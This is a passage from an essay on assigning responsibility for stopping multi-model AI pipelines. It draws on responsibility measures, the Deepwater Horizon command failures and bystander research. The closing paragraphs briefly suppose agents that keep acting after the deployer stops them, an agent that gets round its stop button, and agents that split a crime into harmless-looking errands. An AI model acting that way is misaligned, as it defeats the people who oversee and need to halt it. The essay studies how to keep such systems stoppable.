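A silent model is only a cause, but suppose an engineer is supposed to raise each alarm. If three alarms are needed to stop the system and nobody raises one, every engineer can say that hers alone would have made no difference. None can say this if one alarm is enough, which is a good reason to let a single alarm stop the system. However, this rule causes more false stops. If each of five alarms goes off wrongly on 1% of days, independently of the others, a one-alarm rule stops the pipeline unnecessarily on about 4.9% of days, and a two-alarm rule on about 0.1%. Where a short pause causes little disruption,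 the insurer could let one alarm pause the pipeline and require more alarms for a longer shutdown.

The Shapley value is independent of q only because all the components are alike. If a supervisor who could stop the system alone also does nothing, her Shapley value is q/(n + 1). With five engineers and three alarms needed, she gets 1/2 and each engineer gets 1/10. Her share grows as it becomes harder for the engineers to stop the system. Her degree of responsibility is 1 whatever q is, and each engineer's is still 1/3.

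### Responsibility for the void itself

Another approach is to ask who could have ensured that somebody would be responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) start by counting an agent as responsible for a harm only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. They call a harm with no such agent a "responsibility gap", which is a void in the terms used here.

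Two factories stand on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If they decide at the same time whether to dump it, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump, so neither is responsible if the fish die.

Now suppose A decides first and B sees what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, since it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, but A is still not responsible, because B might have dumped anyway. This leaves a void. But A could have avoided the void by holding back, because B would then have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility for the void second-order responsibility. With a third factory, there can also be a second-order void, which third-order responsibility closes. They prove that if n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and some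 combination of choices is acceptable, at least one agent always bears responsibility of order n or lower.

Jiang and Naumov also give the example of a conference reviewer who doesn't review the paper assigned to him and is therefore responsible for the missing review. If nobody was assigned the paper, the committee chair is second-order responsible. Likewise, if nobody at the insurer had the job of stopping the pipeline, whoever could have given somebody that job could be considered second-order responsible. Second-order responsibility is close to Thompson's design responsibility, but it depends on what someone could have done and doesn't require a duty to do it.

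The method gives an odd result for the insurer. Suppose four engineers decide in turn whether to correct their models, each knowing what the earlier ones did, and none does. Three errors are enough for harm, so the fourth engineer can no longer prevent it. None of the first three could have ensured that no harm occurred, because later engineers could still have caused it. Nobody is therefore responsible in the first-order sense. But each of the first three could have avoided this void, because correcting one model would have left the outcome to the fourth engineer if the other two made errors. The first three are therefore second-order responsible. The fourth made an equally large error but is not responsible at any order, only because he decided last.

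Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility to group responsibility because they think group responsibility can produce a circle of blame. If factory A dumps nothing and factories B and C both dump poison, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together, and each can blame the other. Second-order responsibility falls on B alone. But C also dumped 20 kg, and under the NESS test both factories are causes. It is hard to see why C should be excused just because the fish were already doomed.

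The main result concerns how hard it is to check whether responsibility up to a given order leaves any voids. For the first order, the question is whether, for every combination of choices that leads to harm, there is an agent with an option that would have prevented it for every choice the later agents could make. That question has three layers: "for every", "there is" and "for every". Each further order adds two more, so order d needs 2d + 1. The problem is complete for its class (written Π₂d₊₁), meaning it is as hard as any problem with that many layers. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Forty people with a yes-or-no choice each can produce about a trillion combinations.

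This is a worst case, and a small pipeline like the insurer's is easy to check by hand. But the method assumes that each component acts once, in a fixed order. An orchestrator that chooses components as it goes and sends work back to some of them violates both assumptions.

### Stop buttons that may not work

In the examples so far, people's choices alone decided whether the harm occurred. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases where chance also plays a part. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. When braking, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash only if neither stops.

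Suppose neither car brakes, which makes the crash certain. If both had braked, the probability would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so Mu and Najib treat that part as nobody's responsibility and divide the remaining 0.88. To measure a car's contribution, they assume that the others do whatever makes the crash least likely:

| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
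| Only the first | 0.60 |
| Only the second | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first car's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of harm if the second car brakes and 0.80 if it doesn't, an average of 0.64. The second car's failure adds 0.08 if the first car brakes and 0.40 if it doesn't, an average of 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work.

The same numbers apply to two teams that can each stop a pipeline with a button. One button works 80% of the time and the other 40%, and neither team presses its button. The shares are 0.64 for the team with the better button and 0.24 for the other. If the team with the better button had neglected it until it also worked only 40% of the time, both shares would have been 0.32. A company that used this measure to assign blame would reward teams for poor maintenance, unless it counted maintenance as a separate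 choice.

Mu and Najib show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur, though they don't claim to formalise moral responsibility. The computations are in PSPACE, meaning the memory they need grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but they may take a very long time.

### Knowledge and duty

All these measures compare what people did with what they could have done, and they mostly take for granted what people knew. In their 2009 paper, Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes and is uncertain only about what the others will do. The intake team doesn't fit that assumption because it sees nothing that happens after its own step.

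Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should have expected, given what she believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, each has degree of blame 1/10.

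Suppose the engineer who runs model 1 knows that it is 3% too high, and thinks that each of the other three models is independently equally likely to be correct or 3% too high. With probability 1/8, all three are too high, and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. With probability 3/8, exactly two are too high, and her degree of responsibility is 1. Otherwise there is no harm. Her degree of blame for leaving the error in is therefore (1/8 × 1/2) + (3/8 × 1) = 7/16. If she were sure that the other models were correct, her degree of blame would be 0.

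That raises the question of whether to use what she believed or what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Judged by his own beliefs, he has no blame for a patient's death. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that he should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so somebody has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what the doctor's job required of him.

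Duty is harder to build into these tests. In the Queen of England problem, which Braham and van Hees discuss, someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen didn't water it either, and a causal test that counts the first omission as a cause may also count hers. Braham and van Hees avoid this by leaving the Queen out of the game they analyse, so whoever sets up the game has already decided whose conduct matters. In the insurer's building, a security guard who could have cut the power has the same degree of responsibility for a failure to stop the system as the engineer on call, if either could have stopped it alone.

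A later review by Halpern (2014), *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, includes a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal or typical. This helps with the plant, because people normally keep their promises and monarchs don't normally water strangers' plants. It helps less with a new kind of pipeline that nobody has ever had to stop, because there is no normal practice for comparison. The insurer would first have to assign someone the job of stopping it.

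## What it takes to be answerable for stopping a system

A manager at the insurer could make an engineer responsible for stopping the claims pipeline by adding a line to her job description. Before the insurer can fairly blame her for a failed stop, it also has to tell her what to do on ordinary days, when nothing needs stopping, and give her the password to the orchestrator.

### Seeing to it that the pipeline stops

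In a 1995 passage that van de Poel and Sand quote, the political philosopher Robert Goodin sets three minimal requirements for meeting a forward-looking duty to "see to it that" something happens. The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process is at work that will bring the outcome about, check from time to time that it is still working as expected, and alter or replace it when it no longer seems likely to succeed. She can leave the work itself to other people or to machines, but the outcome alone doesn't fulfill the duty. If an unrelated network failure halted the pipeline on the day it went wrong, the overpayments would end without anyone having seen to it.

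For the insurer, the process could be a single command that halts the orchestrator and its copies, empties the queue and cancels the credentials, plus the phone number of someone at the bank. Checking it means running the command, perhaps on a test copy of the pipeline every few months. It would probably need frequent repairs, because engineers keep changing pipelines. If the payments team adds a substitute for model 4 in March and the command doesn't reach it, a successful test in February no longer shows that the command stops the whole pipeline.

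Someone can also meet this responsibility without achieving the intended outcome. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who must ensure that passengers travel safely. We expect the director to hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected, but a storm may still cause a crash. So the success or failure of a stop doesn't prove whether the responsible engineer did her duty. Before anything goes wrong, a board can check by asking her for the written procedure, the test results and the changes she made after a test failed.

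### How much control the duty requires

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Someone with regulative control could have acted differently or brought about a different outcome. Someone has guidance control, which is weaker, over an action if it comes from her own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. She has it over an outcome if the outcome also depends on what she does, ignoring interventions others might have made but didn't.

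Suppose an engineer notices that the pipeline is overpaying but leaves it running to clear the month's backlog. Unknown to her, a manager would have restarted it at once if she had stopped it. She lacked regulative control over the outcome, because the pipeline would have kept running whatever she did. But the manager never stepped in and the decision was her own, so she had guidance control, and on Fischer and Ravizza's view that is enough to blame her for the overpayments. If her stop button had been broken instead, pressing it would have changed nothing, so we could blame her for deciding not to press it but not for the pipeline's continuing to run.

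Van de Poel and Sand hold that others can give someone a forward-looking responsibility only if she knows at least one feasible process for achieving the outcome, and can monitor it and intervene in it well enough to ensure the outcome under normal circumstances. They reject the stricter requirement that she be able to ensure the outcome in all circumstances. That would amount to regulative control, since she would need a second process to switch to whenever something blocked the first.

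This standard is sensible for buses but awkward for emergency stops, because people need a stop only when something has already gone wrong, and the same fault may have disabled the stop. A command that the orchestrator carries out may fail when the orchestrator itself is misbehaving, even if it works the rest of the time. "Normal circumstances" should therefore include the faults that would make someone want to stop the system. For most pipelines, this probably means having a second method, such as cancelling the credentials from outside.

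### Taking on a duty before having the control

We usually hold people responsible only for what they already control. Van de Poel and Sand argue that someone who takes on a responsibility herself can do so before she has control. In their example, a woman worries about traffic safety in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits or traffic lights. Others can't reasonably make her responsible for the streets, since that is the job of the civil servants or the city council. But if they do nothing, she may take on the responsibility and then look for a way to gain control, by organising her neighbours or running for the council. She only needs to reasonably believe that she can find a workable process and gain control over it.

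An engineer could take on the duty to stop a pipeline in the same way. When she volunteers, she may not know which vendors the orchestrator calls or who holds the bank credentials. She is then also obliged to find out and to get the access she lacks. Van de Poel and Sand warn that this can take a lot of effort and compete with duties she already has, and that gaining control tends to bring new responsibilities.

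One objection is that it is unfair to give someone a duty without the control to fulfil it. A company that names an engineer as responsible for a system she can't stop has arranged for someone to take the blame. Van de Poel and Sand accept much of this. They discuss a diplomat whose government gives him the task of ending the conflict in the Middle East. They think he has a moral responsibility, and not merely an official task, only if he voluntarily accepts it. This condition offers less protection inside a company, where an engineer may accept such a task because she would lose the project if she refused.

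The objection is much weaker once we specify what she has to do at each stage. Until she has the means to stop the pipeline, her duty is to ask for them and say plainly what is missing. We can blame her if she never asks, but if she asks and the head of claims refuses, the head of claims should answer for the failure to stop it.

It also takes less to justify asking for an explanation than to justify blame. According to van de Poel and Sand, we can fairly ask someone to account for an outcome if we have reason to suspect that she controlled it, even if she didn't. If a man suddenly slaps you, it is reasonable to ask him why, even if the answer is that he had a seizure. By the same reasoning, it is fair to put an engineer's name on the emergency plan, provided that the insurer listens to her explanation.

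Drawing on the political philosopher David Miller, van de Poel and Sand suggest that taking on a duty can be obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the situation is, whether the person has or could acquire a unique ability to deal with it, and how closely she is connected to it. For example, a payments engineer who discovers that she alone can halt a pipeline that is emptying customers' accounts can't reasonably wait until stopping it is made part of her job.

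### Four conditions

None of these authors gives a list of conditions for being answerable for a stop. The following one is a synthesis of Goodin's requirements, van de Poel and Sand's account of control and Thompson's volitional criterion, under which ignorance and compulsion can excuse people. A party is fully answerable for stopping a system if it has:

- knowledge: it knows, or should know, that the system has gone wrong and how to stop it;
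- technical means: it can take actions that end all of the system's activity;
- authority: it may take those actions without waiting for someone else's consent;
- an assigned duty: stopping the system is its job, and it has had a fair chance to learn this.

The knowledge condition comes from Thompson's point about ignorance, including his proviso that negligent ignorance is no excuse. Means and authority are both kinds of control, but in a company a person can easily have one without the other. An engineer may have the password to halt a pipeline but not the permission, and a director may have the permission but not know which command to type. The duty condition assigns Goodin's checks and repairs to a particular person.

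A party that meets all four conditions and still lets the system run has little excuse. A party that doesn't meet one of them has the corresponding excuse, unless it is to blame for not meeting it. The conditions don't cover every case of blame, though. A visitor who sees a machine crushing someone and ignores the stop button beside her does wrong, even though no one assigned her the duty to stop it.

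An organisation can meet every condition even if no single party in it meets them all. Suppose an insurer's assessment team compares some finished payments with the original documents and finds the payments 12.6% too high. The payments team has the passwords for the orchestrator and the bank, but only the head of claims may suspend payments to customers. The intake team has the job of stopping the pipeline, because the insurer wrote its emergency plan when model 1 was the only model.

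| | Knows about the overpayment | Can halt the pipeline | May order a halt | Has the job of halting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment team | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payments team | No | Yes | No | No |
| Head of claims | No | No | Yes | No |
| Intake team | No | No | No | Yes |

The insurer as a whole could stop the pipeline in an afternoon, but only if the assessment team's finding reaches the head of claims and the head of claims then finds out who has the passwords. If the pipeline pays 500 claims a day that should each be €1,000, each day of delay costs about €63,000.

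The intake team has the most to explain, although it knows the least about the error. Its duty required it to check periodically that its way of stopping the pipeline still worked, and a single test would have shown that its plan didn't cover models 2 to 4. The other parties had no such reason to look for what they lacked. Someone with a duty has a reason to acquire the knowledge, means and authority to carry it out, while someone who only has a password has no reason to take on the duty. This is a good argument for assigning the duty first, whether by company policy or by statute.

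Thompson wants those who oversee an organisation's structure to be knowledgeable and independent, but admits that these qualities can conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from colleagues they depend on. The same conflict can make it hard to choose who should be answerable for stopping an AI system, because the engineer who understands a pipeline best is often the one who built it and would miss a deadline if it were shut down.

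### Who was in charge on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig owned by Transocean and working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The crew had an emergency disconnect system for sealing the well and releasing the rig from it, which would have cut off the fire's fuel.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the rig had two commanders. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well. The captain was in charge when it moved between wells, and in any emergency. The operations manual let one hand over command to the other by word of mouth, with an announcement over the loudspeakers if possible. (The Coast Guard traces this arrangement to a clerical error by the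 Marshall Islands, whose flag the rig flew.)

After the explosions, the supervisor of the subsea equipment came to the bridge and told the captain he was disconnecting. The captain answered, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing [using the disconnect system]." The supervisor went to the panel anyway. The well site leader there said the crew had shut in the well, but then told him to go ahead. He pressed the button and the panel seemed to show the right sequence, but the signal never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power. About five minutes later, the installation manager arrived. The captain asked him for permission to disconnect, got it, and gave the order to the supervisor, who replied that he had already done it.

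The supervisor had the knowledge and seemed to have the means, but the captain had just told him not to act. The captain had the authority and the duty once the emergency began, but the Coast Guard found that he didn't know he was allowed to activate the system. He asked permission from the installation manager, who had been in his cabin. No one announced a change of command. *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that a witness at a hearing that year was asked about the importance of knowing who is in charge in an emergency. "It never occurred to me to ask," he said, and he acknowledged that his company had no written policies on handing over command. The Coast Guard did find a procedure in the operations manual, so the main problem may have been that people who needed the rule didn't know it.

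It isn't clear that the confusion changed the outcome. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) accepts that there was confusion about who could decide, but finds no indication that it helped cause the casualty. The Coast Guard says only that it may have affected the decision to disconnect. The Marshall Islands seem to have the better argument, since the supervisor had already pressed the disconnect button when the captain asked for permission. The confusion could have mattered only if someone with clear authority would have disconnected earlier, while the system still had power. Neither investigator was disinterested. The Marshall Islands had made the clerical error, and the Coast Guard had examined the rig in 2008 and 2009 without identifying safety concerns. The Coast Guard's Commandant later agreed with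 most of his investigators' report. According to Papavizas's *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon* (2011), he disagreed with its finding that the Marshall Islands had failed to ensure the rig's compliance.

The failure to shut down the rig's engines is a better example of a missing duty. When gas alarms went off on the bridge, an officer had the controls to shut down the engines, which could ignite the gas. She didn't use them because nobody had trained her to and she knew of no procedure that required it. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosions in the engine area. It adds that the decision wasn't simple, because the engines also powered the system that held the rig in position over the well. That is a strong reason to decide in advance who should shut them down and when, since an officer facing several alarms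 has little time to weigh the two dangers.

Goodin's checks were also missing. The crew had switched some gas detectors to a mode that didn't sound an alarm, so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. A colleague told the chief electrician that one automatic shutdown on the drill floor had "been in bypass for five years". The crew held fire drills at the same time every week and never practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig.

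Even perfect command might not have saved the rig after the explosions. The rig had a second method of the kind the insurer's pipeline needs, a separate automatic system for cutting the drillpipe and sealing the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) concluded that the explosion probably triggered this system, but it failed too.

### When several people could act

The officer on the bridge had colleagues around her, any of whom might have thought of the engines. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether the presence of other people in itself makes someone less likely to act. They put university students in separate rooms to discuss problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help.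 Some students believed they were the only listener, some that there was one other, and some that there were four others. The intercom carried one voice at a time, so no student could find out what the other listeners were doing.

| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Sought help before the seizure ended | Average time taken | Chance that at least one listener would seek help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
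| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Within six minutes, everyone who believed they were the only listener had sought help, compared with only 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Many of the students who did nothing were visibly upset and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so indifference doesn't explain their inaction. Darley and Latané attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act, and less blame for not acting, when others could act too.

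The last column is calculated from their results, assuming that each listener acts independently at the measured rate. With five listeners, for example, the chance that none seeks help in time is 0.69 to the fifth power, or 16%. Each of the five is much less likely to act than a lone listener, but the victim's chance of getting help hardly changes.

*Would I Be Helped?* (Richard Philpot and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results from security-camera footage of 219 street disputes in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and on average almost four did. Somebody was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. This doesn't contradict Darley and Latané's earlier experiment, which measured whether a given bystander helps rather than whether the victim gets help from anyone. The situations also differed, because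 people in the street could see the danger and one another, while the students in the experiment could see neither.

A pipeline resembles the students' situation more than the street, since an overpayment is easy to miss and each team sees mainly its own screens. More importantly, stopping a pipeline can take several actions by different people, whereas one bystander can pull two people apart. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would act would be 84%, but the chance that all five would act would be 0.3%. (Rules that require several alarms before a system halts have a milder form of the same weakness.) The students' rates may not hold for engineers, but all five acting would still be less likely than at least one acting. So the insurer can't rely on having many people present, as the victim of a street fight often can.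 It needs one person whose job is to get all five actions done and who knows, like the student who believed she was the only listener, that nobody else will do it.

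## Whether multi-model pipelines reproduce the problem

In 1996, long before AI pipelines, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were handing important work to computers in ways that left nobody answerable for the results. She described four barriers to accountability, including the problem of many hands. The other three are that software developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies own their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms of service.

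Nissenbaum and three co-authors later returned to these four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), arguing that machine learning makes all of them worse. They argue that many hands obscure who caused the harm, talk of bugs obscures that an error may be somebody's fault, and blaming the computer hides the people who could be held accountable. Ownership without liability lets a company that may be to blame avoid answering at all.

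All four could get in the way of stopping the insurer's pipeline. Nobody is sure whose job it is to stop it. The teams regard a 3% error as normal, so they see no reason to intervene. A manager who complains that "the model" is overpaying has not said who should act. And each vendor can withdraw its model from every customer, but its contract may not oblige it to.

Robustness testing makes it harder to excuse a failure as a bug, because engineers have to write down how they expect a model to behave before they can test whether it does so in unusual or hostile conditions. The insurer's engineers did this for each model but never for the four together.

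Cooper and colleagues also combine Nissenbaum's account with Bovens's, and ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have caused the harm. Lawmakers or a company may choose someone who can afford to pay, holds a senior position or can explain what happened. So the insurer can name the person who must stop its pipeline without first finding out who is making it fail.

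### The argument and its premises

The case for saying that pipelines reproduce the problem of many hands, for the duty to stop them, goes like this:

1. The harm arises from the interaction of components.
2. Each component can meet its own specification.
3. Nobody sees the whole pipeline.
4. Stopping one component leaves the others running.
5. No human team has rights over all the components.
6. Therefore nobody is answerable for stopping the whole.

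Premises 1 and 2 are mostly about blame for the harm. They explain why no alarm goes off, but an engineer can halt a pipeline without knowing which of its models is at fault. Premise 1 even counts a little against the conclusion. If a harm really needs several components to interact, removing one or two of them may end it, which means that more people are in a position to end it. (This isn't always good news. Darley and Latané's students were all in a position to help.)

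The argument depends mainly on premises 3 to 5, which state that nobody has the knowledge, the technical means and the authority to stop the pipeline. Someone who lacks any of these has an excuse, but the premises leave open whether anyone should have arranged for somebody to have them. A firm that connects four models and gives no one the power to halt them can be held responsible for that omission. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody was in a position to make the arrangement, and whether this is true depends on who owns which parts of the pipeline.

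| | One company owns everything | One deployer, several vendors | Different owners on an open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm from interaction | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold |
| 2. Each component within specification | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold |
| 3. Nobody sees the whole | Only if the company lets it | Partly | Usually holds |
| 4. The others keep running | Holds without a common stop | Holds without a common stop | Holds |
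| 5. No team has rights over all | False of the company | True, but often harmless | Holds |
| 6. Nobody is answerable | Fails | Fails unless vendors' agents act by themselves | Holds for the whole, fails for each part |

### One company owns everything

If the insurer builds all four models, the orchestrator and the payment tool itself, the errors still compound to 12.6% and each model is still within its limit. The other premises are much weaker in this case. Nobody sees the total, but only because the company hasn't asked anyone to compare payments with documents. Switching off one model leaves the rest running, but only until engineers build a command that stops them all. One could argue that software is far easier to trace and switch off than a government department.

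Premise 5 is false. The only reason each team has rights over just its own models is that the company divided them up that way, and management could give one team rights over all of them at any time. The remaining problem is the one Thompson and Bovens found in government offices, and ordinary management can deal with it. There may well be days when nobody has the job of stopping the pipeline, but the managers who could have given somebody that job have to answer for not doing so.

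A company that owns the whole pipeline still doesn't own the bank. This limits what the engineer in charge can achieve, but she still has her duty.

### One deployer and several vendors

In the original example, the insurer buys its models from three vendors, and premise 5 is literally true because no team at the insurer can switch off vendor B's model. But no team needs to, as long as the model only returns answers to requests. Once the insurer halts the orchestrator and its copies, empties the queue and cancels the credentials, B's model will get no more requests from the insurer. It will go on serving other customers, but that isn't part of the insurer's pipeline.

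The insurer may be unable to stop the whole pipeline if a vendor supplies an agent that acts by itself. Suppose B replaces its price model with an agent that emails repair firms, keeps its own list of unfinished jobs and books appointments with credentials that B holds. Halting the insurer's orchestrator prevents new requests, but the agent may keep working through the old ones. Only B can stop it, and B's staff may not know that anyone wants it stopped. Premises 4 and 5 then both hold, and the conclusion is true unless the contract lets the insurer cancel B's jobs or obliges B to cancel them on request. Whoever signed a contract without such a clause is still responsible for leaving it out.

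How hard a pipeline is to stop depends less on the number of vendors than on whether any purchased component can keep acting after the deployer stops sending it requests. Many pipelines will contain some components that can and some that cannot. Three vendors whose models only answer requests, for example, are easier to deal with than one whose agent holds its own credentials.

Vendors also limit what the deployer can see. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that an orchestrator can't force a vendor's closed model to reveal its reasoning, the constraints it checked or how confident its output is. However carefully the deployer logs its own side, the record has a hole wherever work crosses to the vendor. (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, have a related complaint about the EU AI Act, that duties which rely on disclosure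 by providers don't adequately address fragmented responsibility.)

This matters more for explaining a decision than for stopping the pipeline. Solozobov wants investigators to reconstruct how a system reached a decision and whether the process was adequate, which takes a lot of evidence. To decide that the pipeline must stop, the insurer only has to check some finished payments against the original documents. Fifty would probably be plenty to detect an error of one-eighth in every claim, and nobody would have to look inside a model.

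### Agents of different owners on an open network

The third arrangement has no common orchestrator. People and firms release agents that find one another, trade and pass on work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the nearest real example, RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents hire people to do physical tasks. One listing asked for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. That errand was harmless, and the site is closer to a prototype than to an industry; some users call it a scam. But Krook worries that an agent could split a crime into similar errands, and that the people doing them wouldn't know what they were part of.

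All five premises can be true here. No owner has rights over the other owners' agents or sees what they are doing. Nobody is in the position of the insurer's management, who connected the models and could have assigned the job of stopping them. The user who started an agent might be anonymous. Even if somebody finds the user and the agent is shut down, a courier it has already paid will still deliver the parcel.

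How serious this is depends on whether the harm can continue after one agent is withdrawn. If two pricing agents keep outbidding each other, either owner can end the spiral by withdrawing their agent. If twenty agents each spread the same false rumour, all twenty owners have to act, because each agent can carry on without the others. Suppose every owner has a 90% chance of withdrawing their agent within an hour, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of the two owners does so is 99%, and the chance that all twenty do is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or 12%. The argument therefore becomes weaker the more the harm arises from interaction between agents, as premise 1 says it does.

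The agents may also interact through a platform whose operator can intervene. RentAHuman's operator could presumably remove a listing or suspend an account without owning the agent that posted it. A payment company might be just as effective by refusing to move the money. The only case in which nobody can stop the whole system is when the agents share no platform or payment channel, and even then each owner can be answerable for withdrawing their own agent.

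We might expect a dozen firms whose agents trade every day to organise themselves, but we could hardly expect this of anonymous users who have never heard of each other. The case of the anonymous users, where the argument works best, may therefore not count as a problem of many hands under Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's stricter definition, though it still does under Thompson's looser one.

### Whether models count as hands

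A critic could object that models are not moral agents, so only the people in a pipeline count as hands. On this view, a pipeline of forty models run by one engineer has no problem of many hands.

The critic is right about the models. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends this view by appealing to attitudes, such as anger, through which we hold one another responsible. It is unfitting to be angry at a car for breaking down, and the paper argues that we should be just as detached towards AI systems. It argues this whether responsibility means that someone can answer for an act, that the act is attributable to them or that we can hold them to account for it. On this view AI systems don't undermine our ordinary judgements about who is responsible.

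Adding models to a pipeline therefore adds hands only if it adds people. If the insurer bought a fifth model from vendor A and gave it to the payments team, the pipeline would be more complicated but would involve no more parties. Krook writes that multi-agent systems create a many-hands problem when many agents interact. Strictly speaking, they do so only when different people build or run the agents, or provide the instructions and tools that shape what the agents do.

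But this doesn't refute the argument, because premises 3 to 5 are already about human teams. Even if models aren't hands, they also make a difference by replacing people who would have noticed a problem. A clerk who received an oddly high repair estimate might phone the colleague who sent it, whereas Model 3 multiplies the estimate by 1.03 and passes it on.

Solozobov claims that authority is split inside multi-model systems. An orchestrator has nominal authority over the agents it assigns work to but little view of their reasoning, while the sub-agents have operational control of their tasks but lack the wider context. Neither clearly bears responsibility. In a human organisation the chain of command settles who is ultimately responsible, and Solozobov thinks these systems lack that remedy.

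In a multi-model pipeline, the problem of many hands concerns the people behind the software, since software can't bear responsibility however much information it has. The engineer who runs the orchestrator may be able to halt everything but get no warning that one agent is misbehaving, while the engineer who looks after that agent may see the warning but have no access to the orchestrator. The captain and the subsea supervisor on the Deepwater Horizon were in much the same position. A phone call between the two engineers would often be enough, provided they know about each other.

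The chain of command is missing only when the two engineers work for different companies, because a single employer keeps its hierarchy even if its software has none. Solozobov derives the claim by reasoning and does not test it on running systems. The claim also doesn't cover tightly constrained agents with fixed patterns of delegation, so it probably doesn't apply to the insurer's pipeline, where a script calls four models in the same order every time.

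### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument as follows. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, but machines that learn from their surroundings are very hard to predict and control. Society can either give up such machines or accept that no human is responsible for their behaviour, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

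The problem of many hands and Matthias's responsibility gap can each occur without the other. A hobbyist who runs one learning agent alone may face Matthias's gap because she can't predict what the agent will do. If the insurer's four models were fixed formulas that always overshot by exactly 3%, their errors would be predictable, but nobody would have the job of stopping the overpayments. Giving someone that job would solve the insurer's problem but not the hobbyist's, because her agent would still be unpredictable.

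Krook extends Matthias's reasoning to AI agents, arguing that the agent can't be responsible because it has no legal personality, and that neither the developer nor the user can be because neither can predict what it will do. This goes too far if it means that unpredictability always excuses people, because on Thompson's view they can be responsible if a mistake of that kind was probable. A user who gives an agent a credit card may not foresee what it will buy, but can easily foresee that it might buy something it shouldn't.

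Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias found only one of at least four responsibility gaps. His is the culpability gap, in which people act wrongly but have a legitimate excuse, so nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their decisions to one another because an opaque system shaped those decisions, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because data analysts at a private contractor now have the real discretion. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to carry it out.

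They also argue that bureaucracies and companies produced the culpability gap before learning machines did, through the problem of many hands, and that AI adds new versions. Their example is an automated car, which has a driver, a manufacturer, one company that supplied the digital systems and another that supplied the machine learning. The car also uses data from other people's driving. One agency sets standards for it, another regulates traffic and a third licenses drivers. After an avoidable crash, each of these parties may truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented it. The system's opacity makes each of these excuses more plausible.

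Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat many hands as one cause of the culpability gap and learning as another. For stopping a pipeline, the active responsibility gap matters most of their four, because it is the only one about a duty people have before the harm is done. An engineer may be in charge of the stop button and still think her job is to get claims through faster. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a technical or legal tool to close the gaps by itself. A stop button, for example, doesn't close the active responsibility gap if nobody feels obliged to press it.

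Unpredictability is less of an obstacle to stopping an agent than to assigning blame for what it does. An engineer can halt an agent without predicting its next action, as long as she notices that something is wrong and has a stop that works. Matthias's problem would apply in full if the agent's unpredictable behaviour included getting round the stop.

### An impossibility theorem

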